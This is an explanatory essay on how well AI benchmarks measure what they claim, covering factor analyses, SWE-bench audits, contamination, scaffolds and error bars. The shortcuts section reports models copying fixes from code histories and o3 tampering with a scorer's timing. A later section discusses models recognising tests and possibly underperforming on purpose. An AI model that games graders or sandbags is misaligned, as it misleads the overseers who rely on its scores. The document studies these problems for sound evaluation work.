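Campbell and Fiske also warned that two tests can agree because they share a method, such as an answer format. Desai and colleagues checked for this among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks by estimating how strongly a shared label and a shared answer format each predicted a higher correlation. They first distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers that had to match a reference, and free answers judged by another language model. Both format and label predicted higher correlations, but the coefficient for format (0.275) was about twice that for label (0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks judged by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526, and a shared label no longer predicted higher correlations.

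That second result is weaker evidence than it looks. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used a language model as judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did. Dividing the benchmarks by judge therefore produces almost the same groups as separating refusal from everything else, so the two divisions are hard to distinguish. The exception, SG-Bench's multiple-choice test, is more informative because it grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the other refusal benchmarks.

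The bias benchmarks give cleaner evidence because several of them report separate scores for gender and race. If gender bias is one property, gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse. The average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. A model's gender bias score depended much more on the benchmark than on anything specific to gender.

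The accuracy score of BBQ, a bias benchmark, seems to be mislabeled. In one item, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have failed to notice that the passage doesn't give the answer. BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

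Developers reported only one of the bias benchmarks that Desai and colleagues studied, BBQ accuracy, when they released GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If BBQ accuracy mainly reflects reasoning ability, a developer can report that a new model is less biased than the last when it has mostly become better at reading the question.

### Several abilities inside one benchmark

A benchmark that needs two abilities doesn't fit the one-parameter formula. Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several abilities and estimates how much each item depends on each of them. With two abilities, a common form is

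$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_{i1}\theta_{m1}+a_{i2}\theta_{m2}-b_i)}}$$

where $a_{i1}$ and $a_{i2}$ are the item's dependence on the first and second ability. Take an invented "safety" item with a difficulty of 0, a dependence of 0.2 on safety and a dependence of 1.5 on reasoning. A model with a safety value of 2 and a reasoning value of −1 has about a 25% chance of passing. With the two values swapped, the chance is about 94%. The less safe model is therefore far more likely to pass, and a tester who saw only the item's label would draw the wrong conclusion.

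Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applies this method to the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 items. Six benchmarks were meant to measure general reasoning and ten came from a safety suite, but the analysis did not use these labels. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Both reappeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

Scores on most benchmarks tracked the dimension their designers meant to measure. BBQ was again an exception, as its scores tracked general reasoning much more closely than safety. Desai and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method and a different set of models, so the result is unlikely to be an artifact of one analysis.

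Another exception was WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security. In Ai2's version, a model scores well by refusing or failing to answer, and models that were better at reasoning got lower scores. A weak model could therefore look safe because it knows little. The score is a sensible measure of the risk from a model's knowledge, but it barely measures whether the model is inclined to withhold what it knows.

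A single benchmark could also mix items that measure different abilities. In WildJailbreak, scores on harmful prompts tracked the safety dimension, while scores on harmless prompts tracked reasoning more closely. In HarmBench, scores on requests for things like phishing emails tracked safety, but scores on requests for copyrighted song lyrics tracked it much less closely. A change in either benchmark's average could therefore come from only one kind of item.

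The two dimensions partly reflect Ai2's choice of benchmarks, as Ai2 acknowledges. A collection of reasoning tests and safety tests is likely to divide into reasoning and safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They found three groups, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, whereas Ai2's broader collection had produced a single safety dimension. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HarmBench alone and finds that even there a single dimension fits poorly, though the analysis doesn't establish what the additional dimensions are. Counting the dimensions in a set of benchmarks is therefore not enough to establish how many abilities models have.

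Dimensions can also come from faults in the items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports an analysis of a bAbI task meant to test simple deduction. A typical item gives facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then asks what Emily fears. The 1,000 items fell into three clusters that differed by answer. The answer was always "sheep" in one cluster, nearly always "wolf" in another, and nearly always "mouse" or "cat" in the third. Some of the difference between models therefore came from which animals they tended to name. A model that tends to answer "wolf", perhaps because wolves are frightening, gets credit for deduction whenever that answer is correct.

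The same method gave a more encouraging result for MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Its four main dimensions looked like kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation and recall of facts, and cut across subjects like physics and psychology. The calculation items also correlated more strongly than the recall items with two outside tests of formal reasoning. GPT-5 proposed the names for these dimensions and people revised them, so the names are less certain than the groupings.

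### Is there a general ability?

Nearly all capability benchmarks correlate positively with one another. People's scores on mental tests follow the same pattern. A person who does well on one test tends to do well on others, and psychologists have long argued about why. Many explain it by a general factor of intelligence, which they find with factor analysis. This method looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce the observed correlations.

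Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews attempts to do the same for language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. One factor, which they named "artificial general ability", accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023) had found three factors across 29 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adds a study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors across 60 models, and points out that the number depends partly on the researcher's rule for when to stop adding factors.

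Test scores can share a common factor even if no general ability produces it. Among children aged four to fourteen, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. A factor analysis would find a strong common factor, even though height doesn't affect vocabulary. Among children of the same age, most of the correlation would disappear. Benchmark scores may correlate across AI models for a similar reason, since a developer that releases a larger model has usually also improved its training for mathematics, coding and other tasks.

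#### Taking account of size

Kearns tested whether model size explains the common factor, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicted, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

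Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities" model. Ordinary factor analysis allows for measurement error, meaning the quirks of a particular test, but ignores size. A rival approach, observational scaling laws, takes account of size but makes no allowance for measurement error when it compresses benchmark scores into a few capability values. Kearns combined the two:

$$f_m = w\log n_m + \varepsilon_m \qquad\qquad y_m = L f_m + e_m$$

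Here $n_m$ is the number of parameters (the values set during training) in model *m*, and $f_m$ is the model's list of capabilities. Each capability depends on size through $w$, plus a part $\varepsilon_m$ that size doesn't explain. The capabilities produce the benchmark scores $y_m$ through $L$, the importance of each capability for each task, and $e_m$ is the error. Kearns also rescaled the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum.

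A plain factor analysis put 72% of the shared variance into one factor, which tended to be higher in larger models. The structured model put 41%, 36% and 14% into three factors. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for model size. The results don't quite support that explanation, because a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gave almost the same division (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve appears to have split the dominant factor, and adding size changed little. All three large factors in the structured model also still rose with size.

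Kearns tested prediction by hiding each task in turn, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and using the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to predict the highest 20%. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. It beat size alone on all 19 tasks, so the capability estimates clearly contain information that size doesn't. It beat observational scaling laws on only 12, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. One task, Temporal Sequences, accounts for about 70% of the gap between those two methods' average errors.

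#### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

Developers of the leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release date instead of size. The data came from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard on 6 July 2026, which had scores for 96 model configurations on all twelve benchmarks in the study. A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how long it reasons. Four of the benchmarks were economic, meaning they imitate paid work. These included GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench. Before the analysis, Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and what would count as success for each.

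When Zhu extracted three factors, the first held 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered the first factor's share to 59.6%, but the interval for this change is wide, from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33.

Zhu then used two tests to check whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. In the structural test, Zhu looked for a separate economic factor, using a standard rule that keeps a factor only if it is stronger than random data of the same size would produce. Only one factor passed, so there was no separate economic factor. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance. Three factors explained 81% and reduced squared error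 by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

The structural test suggests one dimension, while the predictive test suggests more than one. Zhu attributes this difference to the tests' thresholds. With 96 configurations, a second factor would have needed a strength of 1.57 to pass the structural rule, and the strongest candidate reached 0.91. The predictive test can detect a much smaller effect. A real second dimension may well exist but be too weak to show up as a factor in a sample of this size.

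The predictive result is not evidence for a distinct economic ability, because the three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average (0.048). The eleven predictors for each economic benchmark also included the other three economic benchmarks, and Zhu notes that hiding all four at once would have been a sharper test. The advantage of three factors appeared with linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees.

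Zhu recommends that designers who claim to measure something new run both tests and report which ones their benchmark passes. For buyers, the 77% may be the more useful number, because someone who knows a model's average on the other benchmarks already knows most of what an economic benchmark would show. Zhu also suggests comparing models released at about the same time, because a ranking that mixes older and newer models mostly follows their release dates.

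#### What would settle the dispute

Adjusting for size or date can't establish whether models have a general ability. If larger models do better at everything because they have more general ability, controlling for size would remove much of that ability too. Zhu makes a similar point about controlling for date, since newer models contain real improvements. The correlation of 0.48 that remained after Kearns controlled for size could come from a general ability, but it could also come from other things that developers improve together, such as training data quality.

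The evidence does support the more modest claim that a model's overall standing is a good guide to its score on another typical benchmark. This is enough to make a single-number summary such as Epoch AI's capability index useful. The evidence is much weaker for a model whose developer has concentrated on one skill, because the correlations come from models whose developers mostly improved many skills together.

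An experiment would be more informative than another leaderboard analysis. Researchers could train several copies of one model on a single skill each, then test every copy on all the skills. If training in geometry also made a model better at interpreting contracts, that would be evidence of a shared ability. If it improved only geometry, the correlations on leaderboards would seem more likely to result from developers working on all the skills at once.

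## What besides ability can change a score?

A model can lose marks for a correct answer or gain them for one it has memorised. Errors like these can lower or raise a score, and they don't reliably cancel out.

| Cause | Usual effect on the score | How testers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys and over-strict graders | Down | Experts check the items that strong models fail |
| Lenient graders | Up | Experts check the answers that passed |
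| Contamination | Up | Testers ask models to recall items, or write a fresh test |
| Shortcuts that satisfy the grader | Up | Testers read the log of what the model did |
| Prompt, scaffold and computing budget | Either way | Testers change one setting and run the model again |
| The model's recognition that it is being tested | Either way | Testers read its written reasoning and compare its behaviour elsewhere |

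SWE-bench Verified has had nearly all of these problems, and its makers and users have documented them unusually well.

### From bug report to test item

Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from the public records of twelve Python projects. For each item, they took a bug report that the project's maintainers had already resolved and restored the code to its state just before the fix. The model is not given the human fix, called the gold patch, or the automated tests that came with it.

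Project maintainers wrote the tests used in SWE-bench to check one particular repair, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. A different repair may fix the bug just as well and still fail the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the library ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they had missed something. To pass, a repair had to display a warning about that setting with exact wording, though the bug report doesn't mention a warning.

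OpenAI worked with 93 Python programmers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench items. Three people rated each item separately on whether the description was clear and whether the tests might reject valid repairs. OpenAI discarded any item in which at least one of the three saw a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. It picked 500 of the rest, including as many of the time-consuming ones as it could, and named the set SWE-bench Verified.

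GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Removing hard items could explain some of that increase, so OpenAI also compared items that its programmers had put in the same difficulty band. Scores rose within the bands too, as would be expected if the screening had removed impossible items and not just difficult ones.

### Unfair tests and wrong answers

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, citing unfair tests and contamination. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 items that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they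 found serious faults in about 82 (59.4%).

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited items, was a test that rejects correct repairs over details of how they are written. One item comes from pylint, a tool that checks code for errors. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a model fails if it fixes the problem but gives the function any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For one item from SymPy, an algebra program, the human repair fixed three bugs, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two.

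The 82 faulty items make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The true share of faulty items is probably higher, because nobody audited the other 362. Checking only the items a model fails also misses tests that are too easy to pass.

Faulty items matter more as models improve. On a 500-item benchmark with 82 faulty items, a model that scores 50% fails 250 items, and the faulty ones are at most a third of those failures. A model that scores 81% fails 95 items, and the faulty ones could be as much as 86% of them. The ranking of two leading models can then depend largely on which one happens to meet requirements that the items don't state.

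OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these repeatedly, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. In a parallel review, engineers working five to a task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

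Some of these tasks had over-strict tests or misleading descriptions, but others had tests that accepted incomplete work. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks, because passing every sound task would give only 70%. Lenient tests could explain many of those passes, and memorised answers could explain others. Passing the tests is also a lower standard than maintainers apply. METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified repairs that passed.

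Benchmarks with written answer keys have the same problem. More than 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, cites a finding by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. If so, a model that answered all of those questions correctly would score about 70% on them. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, yet Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of them in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12. A wrong key usually lowers strong models' scores most, but it can raise the score of a weak model that makes the same mistake as the question's author.

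### Epoch AI's benchmark reviews

In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing programme that rates benchmarks as "Verified", "Flawed" or "not enough information". Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes it as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Later that month Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, announced one new "Verified" verdict, three "Flawed" and four "not enough information".

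Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark Flawed. The "Verified" in its name refers to OpenAI's screening in 2024. Before the labels existed, Epoch had examined the benchmark at length in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), which considered how many items were faulty, how likely contamination was, how varied the tasks were and how much the scaffold mattered. In a typical fault it describes, a bug report mentions a failure with negative hours, but the tests also check negative minutes. A careful programmer might have handled both, so reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the item is unfair.

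Brand and Denain counted that item as faulty because they wanted an upper limit. They checked 40 items that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, judged 14 invalid, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. OpenAI's figure of at least 16% is well above that upper limit. OpenAI used more reviewers per item and could examine 64 attempts at each, which may be why it found more. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual items in either 2026 audit. Outsiders therefore can't settle the matter. OpenAI had released all of its annotations in 2024.

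Under Ganhotra's proposed rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", anyone who publishes a ranking would also publish audit results, the unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers and, where part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, a separate score on that part. The separate score seems the most useful of these to a buyer. If a model leads on the whole benchmark but not on the cleaner part, its lead probably isn't worth paying for.

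### Contamination

OpenAI first suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests for that item require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a setting of that name was added around Django 4.1. It had apparently learned this from public release notes, which came out after the code it was repairing.

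Some of the 31 passes may have been good guesses, but together they amount to 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. The Django item also shows how contamination and unfair tests compound each other. A model that remembers the human repair passes because it knows the name the test requires, while a model that has never seen the repair fails, so their scores differ even if they program equally well.

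OpenAI looked for contamination in other developers' models by giving GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for each item and having it question a target model for up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much the target revealed. For the worst cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5's questions had not given away the answer. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the exact fix when given only an item's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Every leading model tested could do something similar for at least some items.

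Such recall proves exposure but doesn't show how many points it added to the score. OpenAI reports evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but doesn't quantify the effect. It concluded that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities", which goes further than the evidence. The audit and the recall tests show that some of the gain could be spurious, but nobody has shown that all of it was. The decision to stop reporting the score was still sensible, because readers can't separate the real part of the gain from the spurious part.

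Developers could hardly have avoided exposing their models to the benchmark items, because the code, the bug reports and the repairs are all public, and developers train models on public code. Brand and Denain note that half of the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier and nearly half of the items come from Django alone. Some developers now attach warnings to their scores. Ganhotra quotes a note beside GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score in April 2026 that mentions "evidence of memorization". He also quotes a similar footnote from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.7.

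Private tests reduce the risk of leaks, but they are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, against 68.5% for its previous model. Ganhotra points out that the company disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents or how it was vetted. An outside organisation that keeps the items secret and publishes its audits would avoid both problems, as long as developers can't see the items.

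#### Fresh twins of old tests

Researchers have also tried to measure contamination by comparing a model's scores on items that closely resemble its training data with its scores on items that don't. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), cited by Ganhotra, found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the two groups on two older coding benchmarks. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because common kinds of problems are more likely to have close matches in the training data and may also be easier.

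Researchers can check whether models remember a benchmark's items by writing new items that match the old ones as closely as possible, then giving both sets to the same models. A model that remembers the old items should do worse on the new ones. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI made such a test, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. People wrote about 1,200 new problems without help from AI, and the researchers matched them to the originals on features such as the number of steps and the share of people who could solve them. Some families of models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K questions also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

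The method depends on the two tests being equally hard. If they aren't, a tester can use people who have seen neither test to correct for the difference:

$$\text{adjusted gap} = (\text{old}_{\text{model}} - \text{new}_{\text{model}}) - (\text{old}_{\text{people}} - \text{new}_{\text{people}})$$

Suppose a model scores 90% on the old test and 78% on the new one, while people score 85% and 81%. The model drops 12 points and the people drop 4, which leaves 8 points that contamination could explain.

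In 2026 Epoch AI compared models on Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game that is nearly ten years old, and on its sequel, which came out that year. Models know more about the original because players have had much longer to write about it. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games of the original and 35% of its games of the sequel. Top human players win an estimated 85% and 95%, so the sequel is easier. The formula subtracts the human gap of −10 points from the model's gap of −18, which leaves an adjusted gap of −8 and no sign of contamination. But this correction isn't fair here, because players who already win 85% of their games have little room to improve. Mantell and Stewart conclude only that the scores on the original "didn't come solely from prior knowledge". The results support that conclusion but don't show how much prior knowledge helped.

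Benchmark designers can keep adding new items and record their dates. According to Ganhotra, LiveCodeBench collects coding problems this way, so a tester can use only problems that appeared after a model's training data ended. The tester still has to check that the newer problems aren't harder or easier than the old ones.

### Shortcuts

A contaminated model learned the answer in training, but a model can also find the answer, or a way around the task, during the test. Programmers store code with a history of every change, and a SWE-bench item contains a project as it stood years ago. If the tester doesn't delete the later history, the model can find the human repair there. Epoch AI removes all history after the date of the bug report and cuts off network access. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that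 some models had copied repairs from the projects' histories.

Looking up an existing repair would often be the right thing to do at work, but it spoils the test because readers take the score to mean that the model can repair bugs nobody has fixed yet. Testers have to decide which resources are fair and either block the others or tell the model not to use them. Blocking is safer because a model may ignore the instruction, but testers can't always foresee the shortcut. Gabor describes a METR test in which o3 tampered with the scorer's measurement of time, and Stewart mentions that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break one of Epoch's own benchmarks, which is based on a board game.

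A model that copies a repair earns the same mark as one that works it out, so the average score can't reveal shortcuts, and someone has to read what the model did. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that testers should publish every item and response, along with the test conditions, whenever law and ethics allow. To show that this is practical, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. However, publishing items makes future contamination more likely. For a benchmark still in use, it may be better to give the full logs to a few outside auditors and publish them once the benchmark is retired.

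### Prompt, scaffold and budget

Even with perfect items and an honest model, a score can depend on the settings testers choose. The Decoder reports that the same model scored anywhere from 74% to 80% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, depending on the configuration. Popular testing programs word the prompt differently and use different temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers. Two testers could therefore publish scores six points apart without either making a mistake.

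Scaffolds make a bigger difference on tasks where a model has to use tools. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified with Epoch's tools at the time, while its developer had reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Some models in Epoch's runs could not operate the tools, so they failed before their programming skill was tested. Scaffolds still affect stronger models' scores. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

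The token budget limits how long a model can work. Epoch AI allows two million tokens on each SWE-bench item, not counting text stored from earlier steps, and models rarely reach the limit unless they get stuck in a loop. On FrontierMath the limit is one million tokens, and a model that has used 660,000 must submit an answer in its next message. Some scaffolds use the budget to make several complete attempts and submit the best one, which raises both the score and the cost.

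Prompts can also correct for a quirk in the grader. In its prompt, Epoch tells models not to modify the tests, because the grader will use the project's own versions. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename part of the code, update the tests to match, and fail.

In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, and scores improved significantly. It re-ran key models and now leaves older results off its default graph. If it had added new models to the old graph, part of the apparent jump in AI capability would have come from these upgrades.

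The obvious way to compare two models is to give them the same scaffold and budget, but a shared scaffold can still favour the model whose developer trained it on similar tools. To judge the most a model could do, as a safety assessor must, it makes more sense to find the best scaffold for each model. Epoch AI warns that customising the set-up this way risks tuning it to the benchmark. A tester can limit that risk by using practice items to choose the scaffold and running the benchmark items only once.

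### When a model recognises the test

Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. On a safety benchmark, this could make a model look better behaved than it is in ordinary use. On a test of dangerous abilities, a model might deliberately do worse than it could, and the score would then understate the risk. In the 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2's reasoning on the Django item included a remark that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model was trying to pass, so the remark is evidence that it recognised the test, not that it underperformed on purpose. Testers look for signs of both in models' written reasoning, but that reasoning may not include everything that affects the answer.

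### Wrong scores, right order

Quanta Magazine reports that Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. Hardt argues that rankings can be reliable even when absolute scores are not. Researchers choosing between two methods mainly need to know which is better.

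The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a contest in classifying photographs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed, and improvements on the old photographs came with improvements at least as large on the new ones. This suggests that the models had made real progress, although many researchers had feared that the gains came from years of tuning against the same test photographs. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the drop to how Recht's team had selected the new photographs, so it largely reflected a difference between the tests.

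Rankings stay the same if an error affects all the models about equally. Suppose model A would score 70% on a sound benchmark and model B 66%. A fault that lowers both scores by ten points leaves A ahead, 60% to 56%. But if B has also memorised enough answers to gain six points, B leads 62% to 60%. Differences between scaffolds can also change the order, and the gap of nearly 25 points between DeepSeek's two results would be enough to reorder most leaderboards.

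Developers can also change a ranking without using any test items, by training a model on tasks that resemble the test, such as thousands of multiple-choice questions or school arithmetic problems. Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner called this "training on the test task" in 2024. It isn't cheating, and the model may really get better at such tasks, but the ranking then partly reflects how much of this training each model received. The three researchers found that newer models beat older ones on two popular benchmarks even when both had used the same amount of computing in training. When they gave all the models the same extra training on the relevant kind of task, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

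Their remedy is to give every model that practice before testing it. In a 2025 follow-up, Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that rankings from different benchmarks agreed much more closely after such practice, so uneven preparation had caused part of the disagreement. The remedy requires permission to train the models further, which developers of the leading closed models often don't give. The resulting scores measure a model's potential, which may matter to a developer choosing a model to build on, but a customer who will use the model as sold needs the score without practice.

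## When is a difference between two scores real?

Luck can also change a ranking. Two close models might have finished in the opposite order with different items, or on a second run of the same ones. The usual measure of this luck is the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the model's average over many repetitions of the whole exercise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complains that developers print the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be chance.

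### From one item to a margin of error

Suppose a designer draws items at random from a large pool, and a model would answer a share *p* of that pool correctly. Its result on one item is 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, so the average result is *p*. The variance is the average squared distance from that average:

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

Variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct answers on *n* items has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). The score is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root:

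$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{np(1-p)}{n^2}}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Nobody knows the true *p*, so testers use the measured score instead. About 95% of the time, the measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, and this distance is called the 95% margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

Now take a test with 200 items on which model A scores 80% and model B scores 84%. The standard errors are 2.8 and 2.6 points. If the two scores are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances:

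$$SE_{B-A}=\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{200}+\frac{0.84\times0.16}{200}}\approx 0.038$$

The margin is 1.96 times that, or about 7.5 points. B's true lead could be as large as 11.5 points, or A could be 3.5 points ahead.

### Comparing item by item

That calculation treats the two scores as independent, but both models answered the same items, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's result from the other's on each item and so removes the variation they share.

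Suppose A and B both pass 156 items and both fail 28. B alone passes 12, and A alone passes 4. The difference is 1 on 12 items, −1 on 4 items and 0 on the rest, which averages to 0.04. The paired standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{16/200-0.04^2}{200}}\approx 0.020$$

Pairing reduces the margin to about 3.9 points, which puts B's lead between 0.1 and 7.9 points. Measured in standard errors, the lead rises from 1.04 to 2.02. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes a difference of one standard error as very weak evidence, because chance produces one that large 32% of the time. It gives 1.96 standard errors as the conventional standard and describes 5 as beyond doubt.

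This result is still a close call. The formula is only approximate when the models disagree on so few items, but an exact calculation is easy. If the models were equally good, each of the 16 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 7.7% of the time. B is probably better, but testing on another 200 items would be worth the money.

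The coin-toss calculation also gives a quick check for leaderboards. When each model gets one pass or fail per item, a lead of fewer than six items never reaches the 5% standard, however long the test is. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) ran models three times on 161 questions about scientific images. Gemini 4 Carbon got all three attempts right on 103 questions, two more than GPT-6 Astra, but that lead is too small to show which model is better.

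A paired comparison requires each model's result on every item, or at least the correlation between the two models' results, which Miller asks developers to publish. Margins on separate scores are a weaker substitute, and people often misread them. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a leaderboard for professional tasks, gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 75.5% ± 4.7, Opus 5.5 a score of 73.5% ± 4.9 and Fable 5.1 a score of 68.6% ± 4.9. Sonnet's range overlaps both of the others, but if these are 95% margins, the margin on its lead over either model is the square root of 4.7² + 4.9², or 6.8 points. Its 6.9-point lead over Fable just exceeds that margin, even without pairing, while its 2-point lead over Opus is well below it.

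### Related items and repeated attempts

The formula for the standard error assumes that items are independent. Many tests include several questions about one passage, or one problem translated into many languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller therefore calculates clustered standard errors, which add a term for how closely results agree within each group.

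Correcting for clusters of related questions can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the correction roughly tripled its standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34, giving it the precision of about 1,000 independent questions. MGSM, which repeats 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, has 2,500 questions but the precision of about 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only a tenth.

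Repeated attempts at the same item form a cluster too, so three attempts at 161 tasks don't count as 483 independent results. Repetition helps with one source of error, the random variation in a model's answers, and does nothing about the choice of items. If a model attempts each of *n* items *K* times, the variance of its score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{items}}+\frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

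where the first term is the variation in the model's chance of success from item to item, and the second is the average variation between its answers to one item. Miller works through a case in which items are spread evenly from impossible to certain. A second attempt cuts the total variance by a third and a fourth attempt brings the cut to a half, but even endless attempts can't cut it by more than two thirds.

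The table applies this case to tests in Artificial Analysis' current ranking. The margins are for a model that scores about 50%.

| Test | Items | Attempts at each | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset (science problems) | 40 | 5 | 10.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 66 | 3 | 9.0 points |
| HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | 1,000 | 1 | 3.1 points |
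| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual questions) | 3,000 | 1 | 1.8 points |

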